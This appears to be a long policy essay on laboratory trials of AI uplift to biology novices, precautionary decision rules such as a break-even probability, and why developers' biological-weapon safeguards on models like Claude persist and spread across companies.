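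The original analysis counted 56 of the 60 people who requested materials as having asked for the right ones. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found that many of the 56 had requested several items and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people had both the right materials and a workable method in their last attempt, and 12 of them (41 per cent) succeeded. The other 17 failed at the practical work, but 31 people had gone wrong before manual skill mattered.

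If all 60 had chosen correctly and succeeded at the same rate, about 25 would have finished the task instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, since the people who chose well may also have been better at the practical work. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make these mistakes and cope better with poorly worded questions. They expect that a new trial could find more uplift. Their evidence shows that the newer models give better advice on the tasks they checked, but nobody has yet shown that this advice helps more people finish laboratory work.

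Several other SecureBio scientists think people rely too much on inexperience as a barrier. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock, Mak and colleagues, 2026) argues that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. The trial gives this view some support, because over half of the internet group managed cell culture, which the designers had expected to be hard without a mentor. It also gives Olvera's view some support, because about 94 per cent of all participants failed to complete the core tasks.

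The trial's results could overestimate or underestimate what real attackers would achieve. Participants had a working laboratory and all the materials, and some of their tasks were simpler than the real work, so they may have done better than an attacker starting from nothing. But they had only eight weeks, four hours of training in using AI and no strong motive to persist. Four in ten people in the group given AI models never uploaded a picture for a model to examine. A determined person might get more from the same models, although participants who used them more did not do better at cell culture.

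### Results that arrive after the next models

Even a trial of the right size would have been hard to finish in time to inform a launch decision. A company usually has days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release. Hong and colleagues started their trial on 26 June 2025 and published the results on 18 February 2026. Luca Righetti, a senior author who helped design the trial, later wrote for METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, that developers launched four new frontier models while it was running.

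Anthropic described the resulting problem as a "zone of ambiguity" six days after the trial's publication, when it explained why it was rewriting its Responsible Scaling Policy. Its models now pass most of the biological tests that it can run quickly, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing those tests isn't strong evidence that the risk is high either. The company had supported an extensive laboratory trial to find out more. The results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended. Anthropic said this uncertainty weakened its case that the rest of the industry should act.

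Despite the delay, a finding that last year's model gave dangerous help remains useful, because a stronger model of the same kind probably does too. A finding that it gave little help is much weaker evidence about this year's model. A developer could therefore keep running good trials, get reassuring results every time, and still be unable to rule out uplift from the model it is about to release.

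Righetti proposes regular trials, perhaps two a year, alongside quick tests on each new model. The trials would show what a given score on the quick tests means for people in a laboratory. The main difficulty is staff time rather than money. The Active Site trial cost 1.9 million dollars, less than his figure of 2.9 million for LAB-Bench, but it occupied a team of four full-time for more than a year. He expects later trials to go faster now that researchers know how to run them.

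He limits the proposal to releases that a company can partly reverse. A developer that runs a model only on its own servers can tighten the safeguards if a later trial finds uplift. Once people have downloaded a model's weights, the developer cannot take them back, so a trial result six months later comes too late. METR also published his warning that trials may underestimate what a model can do, because they measure the participants' skill in using it as well as the model's ability.

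Reanalyses like the one by SecureBio and RAND offer a quicker way to update an old result. Researchers can find where trial participants went wrong, ask a newer model the same questions and check whether its advice is now correct. If the newer model makes the same errors, the old null result probably still holds for that step; otherwise, researchers know which part of the trial to repeat.

### What would rule uplift out or in

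To rule out uplift, researchers would need a trial in which the whole uncertainty interval for uplift lies below a margin they had set beforehand. Participants would have to use the current model, or one at least as capable, with its safeguards removed, and they would need enough training to use it well. The tasks would have to include the physical steps and have a success rate high enough for a few hundred participants to give a conclusive result.

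The trial would also need to be able to detect the effect of useful advice. Researchers could check this by adding a third group that can ask a human expert questions. If the expert's advice raised success rates and the model's did not, the model would look much safer. If neither did, the trial would show only that eight weeks was too short or that the tasks were too hard for any adviser to matter.

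A small trial cannot rule out danger, though developers sometimes treat it as if it could. In 2026, the AI developer Reflection tested its model Beam by having novices write a plan, with no laboratory work, and comparing Beam's help with that of an existing model, Kimi K3. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) acknowledges the small sample and a significant outlier, then states that "we can only conclude that neither model offers material bio uplift". Reflection may be right about Beam, but a small sample and an outlier are reasons to draw no firm conclusion, not evidence that the model is safe.

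To rule uplift in, a trial would need a confidence interval that lies entirely above the margin, and the trial by Hong and colleagues would have been too small for that as well. Parry and colleagues asked their forecasters to imagine a repeat with 2026 models in which about 25 per cent of the group with models completed the core tasks, against 5 per cent of the internet group. With the same number of participants, that could mean 19 people against 4, a ratio of 4.7 with an interval of roughly 1.7 to 13. Such a result would leave little doubt that the models help, but it would not quite prove at the usual level of confidence that they double the success rate. A developer that saw it should treat the model as dangerous without waiting for a narrower interval.

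No one seems to have reported results from a laboratory trial of 2026 models by early November 2026. Reflection said its own trials were at an early stage. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review published in September, still relied on the mid-2025 trial when it called the evidence on laboratory tasks mixed. After seeing the 2025 results, the forecasters expected little change. Their median prediction was that 7 per cent of people with models would complete the core tasks in a 2026 repeat, rising to 11 per cent in 2030. They may have overcorrected, because they had previously overestimated the models.

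Even a clear answer about novices would only partly settle the question of harm. The same forecasters estimated the chance that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, a disease outbreak in 2028 that led to at least 100,000 deaths or a trillion dollars in damage. Their median estimate fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent after they learned that the models had not helped significantly, and rose to 0.7 per cent when they imagined the fivefold uplift. The risk also depends on things no laboratory trial measures, such as how many people would try to cause harm and whether anyone would stop them.

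## When acting on an unexcluded risk is justified

A developer with a finished model has to decide how to release it, even if a good laboratory trial would take another year. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI added safeguards and left the question of danger open. Neither company set out its reasoning as a formal argument, but both decisions depend on four premises:

1. The chance that the model is above the capability threshold is not negligible.
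2. If the model is above the threshold, the harm could be catastrophic.
3. The safeguards would avert a good part of that harm.
4. The safeguards cost little, and the developer can remove them later.

All four are matters of degree, so the argument can be strong for one set of safeguards and weak for another, even for the same model.

### The break-even rule

Let p be the probability that the model is above the threshold, and L the expected loss if it is and the developer adds no safeguards. L already allows for the chance that nobody attempts an attack or that every attempt fails. Let r be the share of that loss the safeguards avert, and C their cost. The developer pays C whether or not the model is dangerous, and on average the safeguards save p × r × L. They are therefore worth having when p is above

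p* = C / (r × L).

Suppose the safeguards cost $50 million and would avert half of the $1 billion loss expected if the model is dangerous. Then p* is 50 ÷ (0.5 × 1,000), or 10 per cent. A developer that puts the chance of danger at 15 per cent should add the safeguards, even though it thinks the model is probably harmless. If the safeguards cost $5 billion, p* is 1,000 per cent, which no probability can reach. Even a developer certain of the danger should spend at most r × L, which here is $500 million.

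The table gives p* for other hypothetical costs and losses, with r kept at 0.5.

| Cost of safeguards | L = $200 million | L = $1 billion | L = $10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 million | 5% | 1% | 0.1% |
| $50 million | 50% | 10% | 1% |
| $500 million | Never worth it | 100% | 10% |
| $5 billion | Never worth it | Never worth it | 100% |

The same doubt about a model can thus justify safeguards that impose little burden but not those that impose a heavy one. A developer that says only that it cannot rule out danger has not fully justified a safeguard, because the justification also depends on how much of a burden the safeguard imposes.

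The rule does not require a precise probability. Cass Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, separates pure uncertainty, where people can name the possible outcomes but know nothing about their probabilities, from bounded uncertainty, where they know a range. If a regulation costs $100 million and its benefits are between $150 million and $5 billion, regulators should adopt it even if they don't know where in that range the benefits fall. Similarly, a developer that knew only that p was between 15 and 40 per cent would know what to do in every cell of the table. But if it can put no limits on p or L, it cannot use break-even analysis to decide.

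### Whether the chance is more than negligible

A sceptic can reply that nobody has a credible estimate of p, so "not negligible" is just a feeling. Anthropic concedes that its staff disagree about the size of the risk and about whether anyone can usefully estimate it. It also cites a 2023 experiment, similar in design to its planning trial, that found no statistically significant difference between attack plans written with language models and those written with the internet alone.

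Philosophers who defend precaution have tried to exclude far-fetched dangers without asking for a probability. Stephen Gardiner would consider only "credible threats". Sunstein finds this puzzling, because dismissing a threat as unrealistic already involves judging its probability. David Resnik proposes a different test, described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, under which a threat is plausible if there are good scientific arguments for it, such as coherence with other knowledge or a precedent. A threat can pass this test and still be extremely unlikely, so plausibility is a sensible minimum but does not establish that p exceeds p*, as the break-even rule requires.

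For Claude Opus 4, p can be estimated roughly. If the ± figures in the planning trial are standard deviations, the model had about a 30 per cent chance of exceeding Anthropic's limit of 2.8 on a written plan. Real uplift is harder to achieve. If only a third of the models that exceed the limit on paper would also give significant help in practice, p would be 10 per cent, the break-even point in the first example. The main result of the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, published after both decisions, leaves a similar probability, roughly 8 per cent, that the models of mid-2025 at least doubled novices' success rate. Probabilities of this size justify cheap safeguards, but they would not justify expensive ones unless L was also very large.

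### How large the loss could be

The word "catastrophic" can also be abused in another way. If L has no upper limit, p* falls towards zero, and a developer could justify any safeguard, however burdensome, by imagining a worse pandemic. The remedy is to estimate L, even roughly, and accept the conclusion that follows.

Forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues raised their estimate of the chance of a catastrophic human-caused outbreak in 2028 from 0.2 to 0.7 per cent when they imagined models that gave novices a fivefold uplift. The smallest economic loss they counted as catastrophic was a trillion dollars, so the increase of half a percentage point adds an expected loss of $5 billion. If safeguards cost $50 million and averted half that loss, the break-even probability p* would be 2 per cent, while safeguards costing $5 billion would still never be worth it. The $5 billion estimate probably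 understates the expected loss, because some outbreaks would do far more than a trillion dollars of damage, but it overstates how much a single developer can prevent, because the forecasters were considering AI models in general.

Some people would give a catastrophe more weight than its expected harm. Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, thinks a one in 100,000 chance of 100,000 deaths deserves "extremely serious attention", although the expected number of deaths is one. Buchak (2019), in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, offers a formal way to do this. She argues that a rational person may weight each possible gain by a function of its probability instead of the probability itself. In one example, she compares a law career, with a 99 per cent chance of a benefit worth 1, to a music career, with a 10 per cent chance of a benefit worth 10. Their expected values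 are nearly equal, at 0.99 and 1. A cautious person who squares the probabilities values them at about 0.98 and 0.1, and chooses law.

Squaring roughly doubles the weight of a rare disaster. If its probability is q, the chance of avoiding it is 1 − q, which squares to 1 − 2q + q², so the disaster gets a weight of about 2q. In the first example, this lowers p* from 10 to about 5 per cent. The $5 billion safeguards are still not justified, because Buchak's approach, unlike strict precaution, takes costs into account.

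She also argues that when we choose for others and do not know how they feel about a risk, we should presume that they are as risk-avoidant as a reasonable person could be. She has future generations in mind, but a company that releases a model also imposes a risk on people it has not asked. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) similarly argues that risk-avoidance supports the precautionary principle better than a dislike of unknown probabilities does.

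### Whether attackers can go elsewhere

Safeguards on one model achieve little if an attacker can get the same help from another. Suppose safeguards would stop 80 per cent of a model's misuse, but half of the people stopped would switch to an equally good model without safeguards. Then r is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, and p* in the first example rises from 10 to 12.5 per cent. If nine in ten switched, r would be 0.08 and p* would be 62.5 per cent.

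Neither company's threshold accounts for this, because neither baseline includes newer chatbots. A model can therefore exceed the threshold even if an attacker could already get equal help from a free competing model. In that case, the developer's safeguards would prevent very little, even though it was right that the model exceeded the threshold.

The objection had some merit in 2025. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, people could already use OpenAI's o3. OpenAI did not treat o3 as High, and the model later did about as well as gpt-5-thinking on biological tests. Several other developers had not said whether they tested for biological risk.

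Safeguards still matter most on the most capable models, because an attacker who has to settle for a weaker one gets worse help. Companies also face a coordination problem. Suppose two companies offer equally capable models and safeguards would cost each $50 million. If only one adds them, attackers switch to the other's model and no loss is averted. If both do, they avert half of a $1 billion loss for $100 million, so the threshold p* is 20 per cent. With p at 30 per cent, the companies should act together, yet each could argue that acting alone was pointless. A company that goes first is partly betting that others will follow, and the bet is worse where developers let people download their models, because nobody can add safeguards to the copies afterwards.

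Attackers might also get past the safeguards. Anthropic expected people to discover new ways to do so, and it designed its classifiers mainly against methods that work consistently across many questions. The argument still holds, because the safeguards only have to avert a good share of the harm. But r is a guess until somebody measures how often determined users fail to get past the safeguards, and a developer that guesses r too high will set p* too low.

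### The cost to biologists

Biologists are the people most likely to lose time to a biological filter. Neither company has estimated this loss, but if 10,000 biologists each lost 50 hours a year, and each hour was worth $100, it would be $50 million. It would reach $5 billion only if a million scientists lost as much time. Anthropic promotes Claude for biological research, naming Benchling, which uses the model to help researchers structure their data, and Biomni, which uses it to speed up bioinformatics. Each unnecessary refusal causes a greater loss as the models become more useful in biology.

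Decision-makers can easily overlook such losses. Sunstein points to loss aversion, the tendency to mind a loss more than missing out on an equal gain. An outbreak that an AI model helped cause would be widely reported, but few people would notice if a treatment came two years late because the model's refusals had slowed researchers down.

The companies mainly answer that the filters are narrow and that vetted researchers can get exemptions. Exemptions help established institutions more than students, small laboratories and people in countries where a company has few contacts. OpenAI's exemption programme was also not ready when ChatGPT agent launched.

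The costs of precaution can also be unfairly distributed, even when the total is small. In *Precaution and fairness*, Stabell and Steel (2018) propose sharing these costs according to desert, rights and ability to pay. Desert and ability to pay both favor placing them on the developer rather than on biologists. The developer, not the biologists, created the risk, and it earns money from the model and can afford to review access requests quickly. If it leaves researchers waiting for months, they bear costs that it should bear.

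The case for acting early is stronger when a safeguard is easy to reverse. A developer can switch off a classifier in a day but cannot take back advice that an attacker already has. Sunstein notes that uncertainty can become measurable risk as people learn more, and safeguards allow time for that learning if the developer keeps testing. However, removing a safeguard later does not recover the research lost while it was in place.

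### Weak and strong precaution

Environmental lawyers have argued about similar decisions for decades under the precautionary principle, the idea that regulators should act against some threats before anyone has proved them. In the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments agreed on a weak version, which says that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. About 35 scientists, lawyers, policy makers and environmentalists went further at the 1998 Wingspread conference. They called for precautionary measures whenever an activity threatens harm, and put the burden of proof on its proponents.

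Buchak summarizes the strong version in words close to Anthropic's, saying that "if we cannot rule out the possibility of serious harm", we must take serious measures against it. Anthropic's 2025 policy resembles the Wingspread statement in that it requires the developer to show that a model is safe. The policy is milder, though, because a developer that fails to show this may still release the model with better protection.

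Sunstein argues that strong precaution leads "in no direction at all", because every option, including doing nothing, carries some risk of serious harm. An AI developer faces the same difficulty. A model released without safeguards might help an attacker, but adding safeguards might delay a vaccine, and withholding the model might delay it longer. A developer that rejected every option that might lead to catastrophe would have no options left.

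He finds the weak version sensible but close to a truism, and thinks it is more useful to match the response to the strength of the evidence. Weak evidence of harm might call for more research, somewhat stronger evidence for telling the public, and still stronger evidence for controls. Anthropic and OpenAI acted early on this scale, because they imposed controls when the evidence was far from conclusive. The justification for acting that early has to be that the controls impose little burden.

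In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, Daniel Steel tries to defend a version of the principle that is neither empty nor self-defeating. One common proposal is to require a minimum of evidence before precaution applies, but he finds this inadequate because the harms of the precaution may meet the same minimum. Another is to judge a precaution only against the danger it addresses, so that a surgeon who prescribes antibiotics to prevent infection need not consider resistant bacteria. Steel sees no justification for ignoring a plausible harm this way. An AI company would make the same mistake if it considered only the risk of biological weapons and ignored the medical research its safeguards would delay.

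His own solution is proportionality, which he divides into two requirements. Consistency means that the version of the principle that justifies a precaution must not also count against it. Efficiency means that people should choose the least costly of the precautions that meet the first requirement.

Applied to AI models, one version of the principle is that developers should block any scientifically credible route from a model to mass deaths. This would count against narrow filters only if someone described an equally credible route from the filters to mass deaths. Nobody seems to have done so for filters that exempt researchers. Describing such a route would be much easier for a ban on all biological questions, which could delay vaccine work during a pandemic, so the ban probably fails the test of consistency while the narrow filters pass it.

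Efficiency is harder to check. A developer would have to show that a cheaper safeguard, such as monitoring accounts without real-time filters, would prevent much less harm. Neither company published that comparison.

### Why maximin does not fit

Gardiner bases his version of precaution on maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In his example, option A leads to either getting $100 or getting shot, and option B leads to either getting $50 or getting a slap on the wrist. Most people would choose B if they had no idea of the probabilities.

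Applied to every decision, maximin would rule out almost any worthwhile risk. Gardiner therefore limits the rule to credible threats that also meet three conditions from the political philosopher John Rawls: people have no reliable probabilities, care little about the gains they give up, and would face unacceptable outcomes under the alternatives. Critics reply that these conditions make the choice too easy. Sunstein agrees that people should pay one dollar to remove an uncertain danger of catastrophe, but notes that real policies seldom cost so little. In *Maximin* (2020), he calls the rule, in general, "a terrible idea for regulatory policy", though he allows exceptions. *There is no core to precaution* argues that no single decision rule can capture what people mean by precaution.

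The 2025 decisions met several conditions of Gardiner's argument, since the probabilities were poorly known, the threat was credible, and the filters restricted most users little. But as Steel's restatement makes clear, the argument also depends on the precaution removing the worst outcome, and the safeguards only make that outcome less likely. With or without them, the worst outcome after release is a successful attack with the model's help. Maximin compares worst outcomes regardless of their likelihood, so it gives no reason to prefer a safeguarded release to an unsafeguarded one. If anything, it favours withholding the model.

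Defenders of the two decisions therefore need a rule under which reducing a probability counts as a benefit. Both the break-even rule and Buchak's more cautious version of it meet this requirement.

### How much evidence is enough

The evidence of safety also has to be stronger when a mistake would do more harm. Rudner (1953) pointed out in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that no evidence completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has judged the evidence strong enough, and that judgment should depend on how bad it would be to be wrong. For example, we ask for much more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call this the argument from inductive risk.

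A developer can use the break-even rule to calculate how sure it must be that a model is below the threshold before clearing it. Clearing a dangerous model loses the benefit of the safeguards, r × L − C, which is $450 million in the first example. Adding safeguards to a harmless model wastes the $50 million they cost. The first mistake is nine times as costly, so the developer should clear the model only if it is more than 90 per cent sure. It needs stronger evidence if the safeguards are cheaper. If they cost $5 million, it would have to be more than 99 per cent sure.

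One objection is that scientists should report the probability and let someone else decide. Rudner replied that a scientist who reports a probability has accepted the hypothesis that this probability is correct, which again takes a judgement about the evidence. Critics have not found this convincing, and Katie Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees with their criticism of his argument. She still defends a version of his conclusion, arguing that science advisers cannot, for practical reasons, avoid value judgements when they report to policy makers.

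Heather Douglas, another philosopher of science, extended the argument to choices researchers make long before they reach a conclusion, such as how to classify an unclear observation. AI developers make many such choices. Anthropic scored its long virology tasks on the best of five attempts, and OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers when it tested GPT-Rosalind-6. Both choices make a dangerous model less likely to pass and a harmless one more likely to fail. They are defensible but partly depend on a judgment about which mistake is worse.

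Rudner wanted scientists to state their value judgements precisely instead of making them by instinct. A developer could do this by publishing its estimate of p separately from its estimates of cost and harm. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI did so in 2025. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether "cannot rule out" meant a 30 per cent chance of a moderate loss or a 1 per cent chance of an enormous one, so they do not know which estimate to dispute.

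### Conditions for a defensible decision

The argument implies four conditions for acting on a risk that has not been ruled out. First, the developer should be able to describe a concrete threat, because otherwise it cannot estimate the loss or know what to block. Second, its doubt should rest on steadily rising test results or a score close to a limit, not just on the possibility of danger. Third, the burden of its safeguards should be small relative to the loss they might prevent. Fourth, it should state what evidence would lead it to remove them.

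Both companies described a concrete threat, a person with limited training who gets detailed help over weeks or months, and designed their filters and account monitoring around that person. Neither published an estimate of how many such people there might be, and L depends on that number.

Anthropic had two reasons for precaution. Claude Opus 4's uplift of 2.53 was close to the limit of 2.8, and Anthropic reported that within about a year Claude had gone from doing worse than world-class experts on virology troubleshooting to comfortably beating them. OpenAI could point to ChatGPT agent's gains in troubleshooting laboratory protocols, but it had published no limit, so outsiders could not check how close the model came to one. The case for precaution is weakest for gpt-5-thinking, which hardly improved on o3, a model OpenAI had placed below the High threshold. Under the European Commission's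 guidelines on precaution, which Sunstein discusses, measures should be consistent with similar ones taken before.

Anthropic's clearance of Claude Sonnet 4 is easier to justify under the break-even rule than under the company's own standard of proof. If the planning trial were the only evidence and 2.8 marked the threshold, the chance that Sonnet 4 exceeded it would be at most about 5 per cent on either plausible reading of the ± figures, compared with 30 per cent or more for Opus 4. With p* at 10 per cent, Anthropic was right to treat the two models differently. A p* of 1 per cent would be reasonable if extending finished classifiers to a second model cost very little. The clearance would then be doubtful again, especially as the trial used a weaker snapshot of Sonnet 4.

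The burden of the safeguards was probably proportionate for both companies. The filters were narrow, and Anthropic measured only modest increases in refusals and computing for an early version. Security took much more work, but protecting the weights also protects the company's main asset and prevents many other kinds of misuse, so only part of that work counts towards C. The largest unknown is how much research was lost, and a large enough loss could overturn this judgement.

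The companies differed most on whether they described a way to remove the safeguards. OpenAI described none. Anthropic wrote that it "may remove or adjust" the protections if further tests cleared Claude Opus 4, though it has kept them since. This only loosely meets the condition that there be a way to remove them. Anthropic did not promise to remove anything, and its announcement set no date for reaching a conclusion, so the safeguards could stay in place even if nobody ever determined whether the model needed them.

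## Why the safeguards persist and spread

Anthropic described the ASL-3 safeguards on Claude Opus 4 as a "precautionary, provisional action". It has since extended them to newer models and does not appear to have used its stated option to remove them. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 and dropped several promises about future models, but GovAI found that the rewrite lowered none of the protections already in place.

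### The record after Claude Opus 4

Anthropic applied the safeguards to Claude Opus 4.1 in August 2025 without making a new decision about the model's abilities. Its *System Card Addendum* (2025) classed the model as an incremental improvement that was not "notably more capable" than Claude Opus 4, so Anthropic's policy required no new tests. The company voluntarily ran some automated tests. It concentrated on ruling out ASL-4, since the model already had ASL-3 protection, and gave low priority to saturated tests.

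Anthropic changed its wording in 2026, after it replaced CBRN-3 with CB-1, its category for known chemical and biological weapons. The company now wrote that it would "treat" a model as having CB-1 capabilities. It was still uncertain, and in July it conceded that it was "difficult to say with full confidence" whether a model passes the threshold. *Behold Mythos!* (2026), a news summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports similar language about Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June together with Claude Fable 5, a public version with safeguards.

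In September Anthropic went further, writing of Claude Mythos 5.1 that "we judge that the model has CB-1 capabilities". It explained that this means the model can meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon.

| Model | Date | Lower threshold (CBRN-3, later CB-1) | Upper threshold (CBRN-4, later CB-2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | Could not rule out | Ruled out with confidence |
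| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | Safeguards carried over as a precaution | Below, on automated tests |
| Claude Mythos 5 | June 2026 | Treated as having it | Judged below, but much less clearly than before |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | Treated as having it | Judged below, by comparison with Mythos 5 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | Judged to have it | Judged below, with some uncertainty |

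The September judgement is the first in this list to assert the lower capability outright. Seven months earlier, Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of Anthropic's policy, had written in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that the company still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high. No laboratory trial of 2026 models has yet been reported, so the change presumably reflects better test results or expert opinion. Anthropic still used weaker wording for the smaller Claude Sonnet 5.5, writing of "treating" it as having CB-1 capabilities.

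### Why a new model inherits the old one's safeguards

A developer that could not rule out danger from one model will rarely be able to rule it out for a stronger one. On the planning trial alone, Claude Opus 4 had roughly a 30 per cent chance of exceeding Anthropic's limit for acceptable uplift. A successor that helps novices at least as much must have at least the same chance, until new evidence changes the estimate of how much these models help. Anthropic reasoned this way about Claude Opus 5. The company could not say whether Opus 5 passed the CB-1 threshold, but it was broadly more capable than Claude Sonnet 4.6 and other models that Anthropic had already "conservatively treated" as passing. Opus 5 therefore received the same ASL-3 protections as its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.8.

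The same reasoning could also justify removing the safeguards. If a good trial showed that the strongest model gave novices little help, a developer could clear every weaker model at once. But the strongest model is the most likely to give dangerous help, and a stronger one would probably exist by the end of the trial.

Companies also sell smaller, cheaper models that are weaker than their best ones and do not automatically get the same safeguards. Anthropic thought Claude Sonnet 5, a mid-sized model released in June 2026, would give only limited help to people who could not otherwise develop biological weapons, though it was uncertain. But smaller models are improving too. Anthropic ruled out CBRN-3 capabilities for Claude Sonnet 4 in May 2025, but later treated Sonnet 4.6 as having CB-1 capabilities. On SecureBio's virology test, where human experts average 22.1 per cent, Sonnet 5 scored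 45 per cent, close to Opus 4.8's 47 per cent.

Once older models have saturated a test, developers also cannot use it to rule out danger in new ones. Opus 4 scored 83 per cent on the first of Anthropic's long virology tasks, and Opus 4.1 scored 86. More than a year later, Anthropic reported 80.2 per cent for Opus 5, the best result from several snapshots. All three scores are at or above the level that once counted as ruling danger in, and they are of little use for judging which model is the most capable. For Opus 5, Anthropic also left out the rule-out threshold of 50 per cent and gave only a level above which it considers performance "notable".

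One of the three tests for known weapons, SecureBio's design task on DNA orders, has not saturated. Opus 5 did not reach even the lower of the task's two levels of concern. But Anthropic doubts that differences in score on this task reflect differences in what people could do in the real world, so the result may not count in the model's favour.

A fixed baseline has a similar effect. Anthropic measured uplift for CBRN-3 against the tools of 2023, so a gain over those tools still counts however much the alternatives improve. Suppose the margin is an uplift of 2.0 and each new model raises novices' success rate by a fifth, starting from the 2023 tools. The fourth model reaches 1.2⁴, or about 2.07, and crosses the margin. If the developer compared each model only with its predecessor, uplift would be 1.2 every time and no model would cross.

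The fixed baseline detects small gains that slowly add up, but it also keeps a model over the threshold after free competitors have caught up with it.

### Why the missing proof stays missing

Anthropic would need tests that ruled out the danger before it could remove the ASL-3 safeguards from Claude Opus 4. It had added them because it lacked that evidence, and once they were in place, it had less reason to look for it.

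Anthropic says that when the protections required at a threshold already exist, it is "less consequential" to determine precisely whether a model has crossed that threshold, and that it may discuss the question in less detail. For models that do not advance the frontier, it may skip expensive work such as uplift trials, because the results are unlikely to change its assessment. It ran no uplift trial or expert red-teaming for either Opus 4.1 or Opus 5.

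A company that adopts inexpensive safeguards on weak evidence can sensibly keep them without paying for better evidence. Suppose a trial costs $2 million and has a one in five chance of clearing the model, which would save the company $5 million in classifier costs. The expected saving is $1 million, half the cost of the trial, so the trial is not worth running.

This calculation leaves out the cost to biologists outside the company. If the filters also cost them $50 million in lost time, a one in five chance of removing the filters would be worth $11 million in total, and the trial would be well worth its price. But the company would pay for the trial and receive only a small part of the benefit. The figures are hypothetical, but they suggest that a developer will run too few trials on its own, and that others, such as governments or research funders, have reason to pay for them.

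Habits inside Anthropic also help keep the safeguards in place. In Karnofsky's account, making the models hard to misuse took work from many departments with other priorities. Engineers had to build the classifiers into the systems that serve customers and keep them running cheaply. Other staff had to handle complaints about false alarms, decide on exemption requests, and make sure that partners who offer Claude on their own platforms ran the same checks. He believes Anthropic would not have managed this without something very like its scaling policy.

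Staff can reuse much of this work for the next model, so extending the safeguards takes far less work than introducing them did. Under the break-even rule, a smaller chance of danger is therefore enough to justify extending them.

Anthropic also has to explain changes to the safeguards. In May 2025 it published a report on why it believed it met the ASL-3 standard. Karnofsky writes that when staff discuss granting an exemption or altering the classifiers, people often point out that the company will have to justify the change in its next update to that report. He likes this pressure because it discourages changes that add risk without forbidding them. It discourages loosening the safeguards more than tightening them, since few readers would demand a justification for extra caution.

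Karnofsky is "pretty uncertain" whether robustness on this narrow set of topics deserved all the attention it got. He also worries that Anthropic's focus on protecting model weights led it to neglect many small, unglamorous security improvements that would have helped against a wider range of threats. Staff disagreed about what the ASL-3 security standard required. Some thought it meant stopping skilled employees with authorised access from stealing the weights, which he considers unrealistic in the time available, while others thought it required less. When a policy requires a safeguard, a company can therefore keep spending resources on it after better uses for them have appeared.

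### How the safeguards reach other companies

Safeguards also spread by imitation. Anthropic reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first policy, and that some companies have since built similar classifiers for biological weapons. GovAI counts 11 other companies with comparable frameworks. It is hard to tell imitation from independent judgement, because the companies also saw their own models improve on the same kinds of test.

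Anthropic's 2026 policy adds a more formal mechanism. According to GovAI, the company promises a significant effort to match a competitor's protections if it has strong evidence that they are more effective and can match them at a comparable cost. If several companies made the same promise, one company's improvement could raise the standard for all of them. But for its more ambitious measures, Anthropic now starts from a lower level and moves up only if others do or if it has a clear lead. If every company followed that rule, the standard could stay where it is, with each company waiting for another to move.

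Laws may eventually make these safeguards mandatory. Karnofsky observes that policymakers care a great deal about feasibility, so it is much easier to require something developers already do than something nobody does. California, New York and the European Union have begun to require frontier developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk. In February 2026, Karnofsky thought no regulation had come close to requiring specific, ambitious safeguards. Biological classifiers are an obvious candidate for such a requirement, because several companies have shown that they can run them.

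### The same doubt at the next threshold

When Anthropic could not rule out CBRN-3 for Claude Opus 4, it still had to show that the model was below CBRN-4, the threshold for help to state programmes. It was confident that the model was below CBRN-4, but the evidence was fairly thin. Anthropic and its contractor Faculty set six computational biology tasks, and every model scored clearly below the rule-out bar on four of them. On one of the other two, half of the outputs from the two Claude 4 models were above the bar, though Anthropic found that models could sometimes score well by finding published answers. A single specialist then questioned helpful-only versions over two days and found some uplift in at least one area, but thought the model unlikely to help experts to a seriously worrying degree.

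The remaining test, SecureBio's "creative biology" questions about engineering harmless organisms, had no pass mark. Anthropic counted it as weak evidence of safety if a new model did about as well as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but warned of a "frog-boiling effect", in which small gains add up unnoticed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 0.41, Opus 4 averaged 0.45, and Anthropic reported 0.48 for Opus 4.1, with margins of 0.08 to 0.10 on each, so no comparison between successive models would have caused alarm. Yet SecureBio's researchers expected human experts to score only about 0.10, a level all three models had probably already passed.

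Comparing a new model with an earlier one has opposite effects at the two thresholds. Anthropic already suspects that the earlier model crosses the lower threshold, so a new model that resembles it receives the safeguards. But Anthropic has cleared the earlier model at the upper threshold, so a similar new model is likely to pass there too.

The February 2026 policy replaced CBRN-4 with CB-2. A model reaches CB-2 if it can replace the world-leading specialists whose scarcity is now the main barrier to novel weapons, so that a well-resourced team would no longer need to recruit one. This seems harder to meet than a condition of substantial help to a state programme, because a model can greatly speed up a team's work without replacing its best scientist.

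In June 2026 Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 did not cross CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Under the old definition, that finding would have been hard to distinguish from crossing CBRN-4. Anthropic had changed the definition four months before it released the model, so the change was not a response to the Mythos 5 results, but it affected what they meant.

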